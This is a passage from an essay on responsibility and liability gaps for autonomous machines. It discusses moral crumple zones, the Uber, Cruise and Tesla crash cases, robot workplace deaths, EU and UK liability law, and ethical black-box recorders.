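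The third step also fits some current systems imperfectly. Many neural networks don't learn while they are in service. Engineers train, test and release each version, and identifiable people decide to release it. Those people still can't read the network's rules, so they may not know exactly what they are releasing.

### Many hands, and control arranged in advance

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility still exists but is spread among many people. Computer scientists call this the problem of many hands. In the case of the late tablet, the programmer may have assumed that a tester would find the mistake, and the tester may have assumed that the specification covered clock changes. Both are partly to blame, but each share may be so small that nobody feels obliged to explain anything to the woman.

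*Ethics Aspects of Embedded and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) proposes a framework that traces abnormal behaviour to the responsible agents, "be they human or software", according to how much autonomy the system has. This should help engineers find the component to repair. But software can't compensate anyone or apologise, so a person or company still has to answer for putting it into service.

A second reply is that people can secure responsibility in advance by keeping "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it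 can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour.

Neither condition requires somebody to approve each action. A train that brakes by itself can meet both, while a system whose operator presses "confirm" 500 times a day without time to read the screen may meet neither. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, which is the same dispute as the one over whose expectations count. The tracing condition is easier to use, because an organisation can name the person before deployment and check what she understands. An organisation that doesn't do this can be blamed for that failure.

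Burton and colleagues apply a similar idea to design. They hold that responsibility requires control over an action and knowledge of its likely consequences, and that negligent ignorance is no excuse. To strengthen both control and knowledge, they suggest that a team with moral and technical competence should discuss borderline cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. The team would settle each case by reflective equilibrium, going back and forth between intuitions, principles and practical facts, as Porter and colleagues do for trade-offs. This gives the manufacturer more control over what it specifies, but Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover harm from events after the design phase.

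### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can also be blamed for harm they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Air France Flight 447 is one of the main examples. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose, which put the aircraft into a stall. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which wrongly suggested that he had made things worse. All 228 people on board died. American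 news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, although research has found people take over badly in emergencies and lose skills they rarely use. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, no matter how much of it the software controls.

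Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident.

This evidence comes from a few well-known cases and their press coverage, and it shows where blame fell but not how much of it the operators deserved. The Air France pilots, for instance, did have the time and information to recover. The concept is most useful as a design test. If a care robot sends the daughter 40 alerts a day and she misses the one about a fall, its maker could say the robot warned her. The maker should have asked beforehand whether anyone could respond to 40 alerts a day.

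### From an incomplete specification to an uncompensated victim

The "semantic gap", one of three gaps that Burton and colleagues connect, is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. It arises from the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. For example, a car's vision software might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one image and only 26% in the next, almost identical image. Nobody intends this, but no specification can rule it out on every street.

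The semantic gap leads to a responsibility gap because a system's makers may not deserve blame for behaviour that they did not intend and could not foresee. There is also a liability gap if nobody was careless, because a victim whose claim depends on carelessness gets no compensation.

English law shows how the liability gap arises. If a human carer negligently injures the woman, the carer's employer has to pay under the rule of vicarious liability, even if it chose and trained the carer well. A robot is not a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong, so the employer can't be vicariously liable if a robot causes the same injury. The woman then has to show that the care company was careless in choosing or maintaining the robot, or claim against the manufacturer.

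Burton and colleagues note that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim against manufacturers without proving fault, but probably excludes software delivered over the internet. Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect appeared after the product left their hands, which makes claims harder when a system learns or receives updates.

If victims must prove that a company was careless before it has to compensate them for harm caused by its robots, the company can have an incentive to use robots even when they are more dangerous than people. Suppose a company's human carers cause £100,000 of harm a year, and it has to pay for all of it. Robots would cause £150,000 of harm a year, but victims could prove the company's carelessness for only £30,000 of it. Switching to robots would save the company £70,000 a year in compensation.

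Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that it neither rewards nor punishes a company for replacing a person with a machine of equal risk. They would treat the robot as a person only to make its user liable as an employer would be. In the example, the company would then pay the full £150,000 and keep its human carers. A court would still have to decide what counts as negligence by a robot. It could ask whether the same act by a human carer would have been negligent, but this comparison works poorly when the robot makes a mistake that no human would make.

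### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges.

According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 2019, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At roughly 40 mph, it was then about 100 metres away, more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her and had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode and programmed their system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. Managers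 had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Vasquez, was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This is close to what Elish predicted, but Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat. Her one task was to watch the road, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak supervision and its failure to guard against the complacency that comes with watching a machine that usually works. Managers made those decisions with time to think, so it is hard to justify a criminal sentence for the driver alone. There was also little of a responsibility gap, because identifiable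 people made most of the important decisions.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A technical review for Cruise found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after such a collision.

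Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, and someone at Cruise chose it. In a clear example of a semantic gap, the developers had not made the car check whether anyone was under it before moving, whereas an ordinary driver would get out and look.

The official penalties were mainly for Cruise's conduct after the crash. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not clearly tell regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over its incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The press reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

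The car's video showed the dragging, so the evidence existed from the first night, but the company controlled it and decided how to present it.

### Key Largo, 2019, and the verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using the driver-assistance system Autopilot. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

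The case against Tesla concerned decisions by its designers. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three alleged defects:

- If Autopilot shut down because a driver had kept his hands off the wheel, he could turn it on again at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
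- It neither alerted McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

McGee admitted that he had not driven safely. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reports that she also let the claim about inadequate warnings go to trial, because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Tesla says that it gave extensive warnings and that the alleged failure to warn did not cause the crash.

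In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. If the first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of the loss, the full loss was about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

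Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

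The parties fought over records here too. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the plaintiffs wanted "augmented videos", which Tesla typically produces to show what a car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding before a crash. The Washington Post later reported that an outside expert had recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data. Tesla argues that the evidence about its data handling unfairly prejudiced the jury.

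The jury still gave the driver most of the blame, which seems reasonable since he had stopped watching the road at 62 mph. But it rejected the idea that his fault cleared the company. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, long after the period in which Elish expects blame to focus on the operator.

### Robots at work

Deaths involving industrial robots began before the machines could learn. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The system had no adequate warning or safeguard for a person in the rack, and a jury later awarded his family $10 million against the company that built it. The robot had made no morally significant decision, and an ordinary product claim was enough to hold the company liable.

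A death in South Korea in November 2023 was closer to the cases that worry Matthias. A robot arm that sorted boxes of vegetables grabbed a technician who was inspecting its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. According to early reports, the robot had mistaken him for a box. The police said they would investigate the site's safety managers for negligence. The managers may have been at fault, but an investigator would also want to know why an arm that can't tell a man from a box could move while someone was working on it.

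### What the law requires

Laws on compensation and laws on approval do different jobs. The first determine who pays after an accident, and the second determine what a manufacturer must show before it sells the machine. As of December 2026, the main European and British laws are at different stages:

| Law | Start | Who is responsible | What they or the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, or an importer or other supplier in some cases | The claimant proves a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault |
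| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | 20 January 2027 | Mainly the manufacturer | The machine meets the safety requirements; an independent body assesses certain learning safety functions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mainly the provider, with some duties for the organisation that uses the system | Risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy, among other things |
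| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In stages, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | An authorised company for how the car drives | The car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it |

The Product Liability Directive removes several obstacles that Burton and colleagues found in English law, though only within the EU. Software counts as a product however it is supplied. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

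The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

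The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination is not enough by itself for a claim. If the care robot mentions the woman's incontinence tablets in front of a guest, she can't claim under the directive for embarrassment alone. She would have to rely on data protection law or another national rule.

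The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act mostly work before an accident. Porter and colleagues note that assurance cases often inform approval in heavily regulated industries. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. When these duties begin, organisations that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an overseer without enough time to act could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

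The UK Act deals with this danger most directly. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives. She still has to respond if the car signals her to take over, and she becomes responsible again when the transition period ends. The length of that period matters a great deal, as the Air France crash suggests. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, as regulators accused Cruise of doing in California, and restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car drives itself when it doesn't.

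Victims of self-driving car accidents in Britain claim first from the car's insurer, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. They have to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Burton and colleagues welcome this but call it an ad hoc solution, because it doesn't cover people injured by delivery or care robots.

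### Event recorders and the ethical black box

All these laws depend on evidence about what the machine did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously store time-stamped data from the sensors, the robot's internal decisions and the commands to its motors. The decision log in Trentesaux and Karnouskos's controller would be one part of such a record.

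*Robot Accident Investigation* imagines a case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about aimlessly. The robot should have called for help. To find out why it didn't, an investigator would need to know at least:

- when the robot last detected the woman, and what it classified her as
- whether it registered a fall, and which rules then applied
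- whether it tried to call anyone, and whether the network and battery were working
- which software version and personal settings it was using
- what commands it sent to its motors, and what it actually did.

The second item distinguishes a perception failure from a bad rule. If the log records no fall, the robot may have missed one, or the woman may have lain down deliberately and fallen ill later. Only images or other raw sensor data could show which happened, and these are also the most intrusive data in the robot.

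A log of decisions at one kilobyte a second fills about 86 megabytes a day, while ordinary video at five megabits a second fills about 54 gigabytes. A manufacturer might therefore keep the decision log for a year but only a few seconds of video around an accident. That works for a collision, which a sensor can detect, but a person's fall that a home robot missed would not trigger the recorder. To capture such a fall, the robot would have to always keep the last several hours of video, which could include a woman dressing or receiving visitors in her home.

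Rules for cars avoid some of this conflict by limiting what is recorded. New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. The recorder must not store data that identify the owner. UN Regulation 157 requires a separate log for automated lane-keeping systems. The log records when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. This is usually enough to determine whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the car failed to brake for someone.

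The Machinery Regulation goes further for software that performs safety functions. The machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. It must also be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These records are for showing the authorities that the machine complies. An injured worker would probably need a court order to get them.

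For a care robot, the best compromise may be to keep the video encrypted on the device, overwrite it after a day, and require two keys to open it, one held by the woman it cares for or someone she trusts, and the other by an independent investigator. Her son could not then use the recorder to watch her, and the manufacturer could not choose which parts to show. But if she dies and the only person with her key is the relative who switched off the robot's alarm, that relative could keep the video locked.
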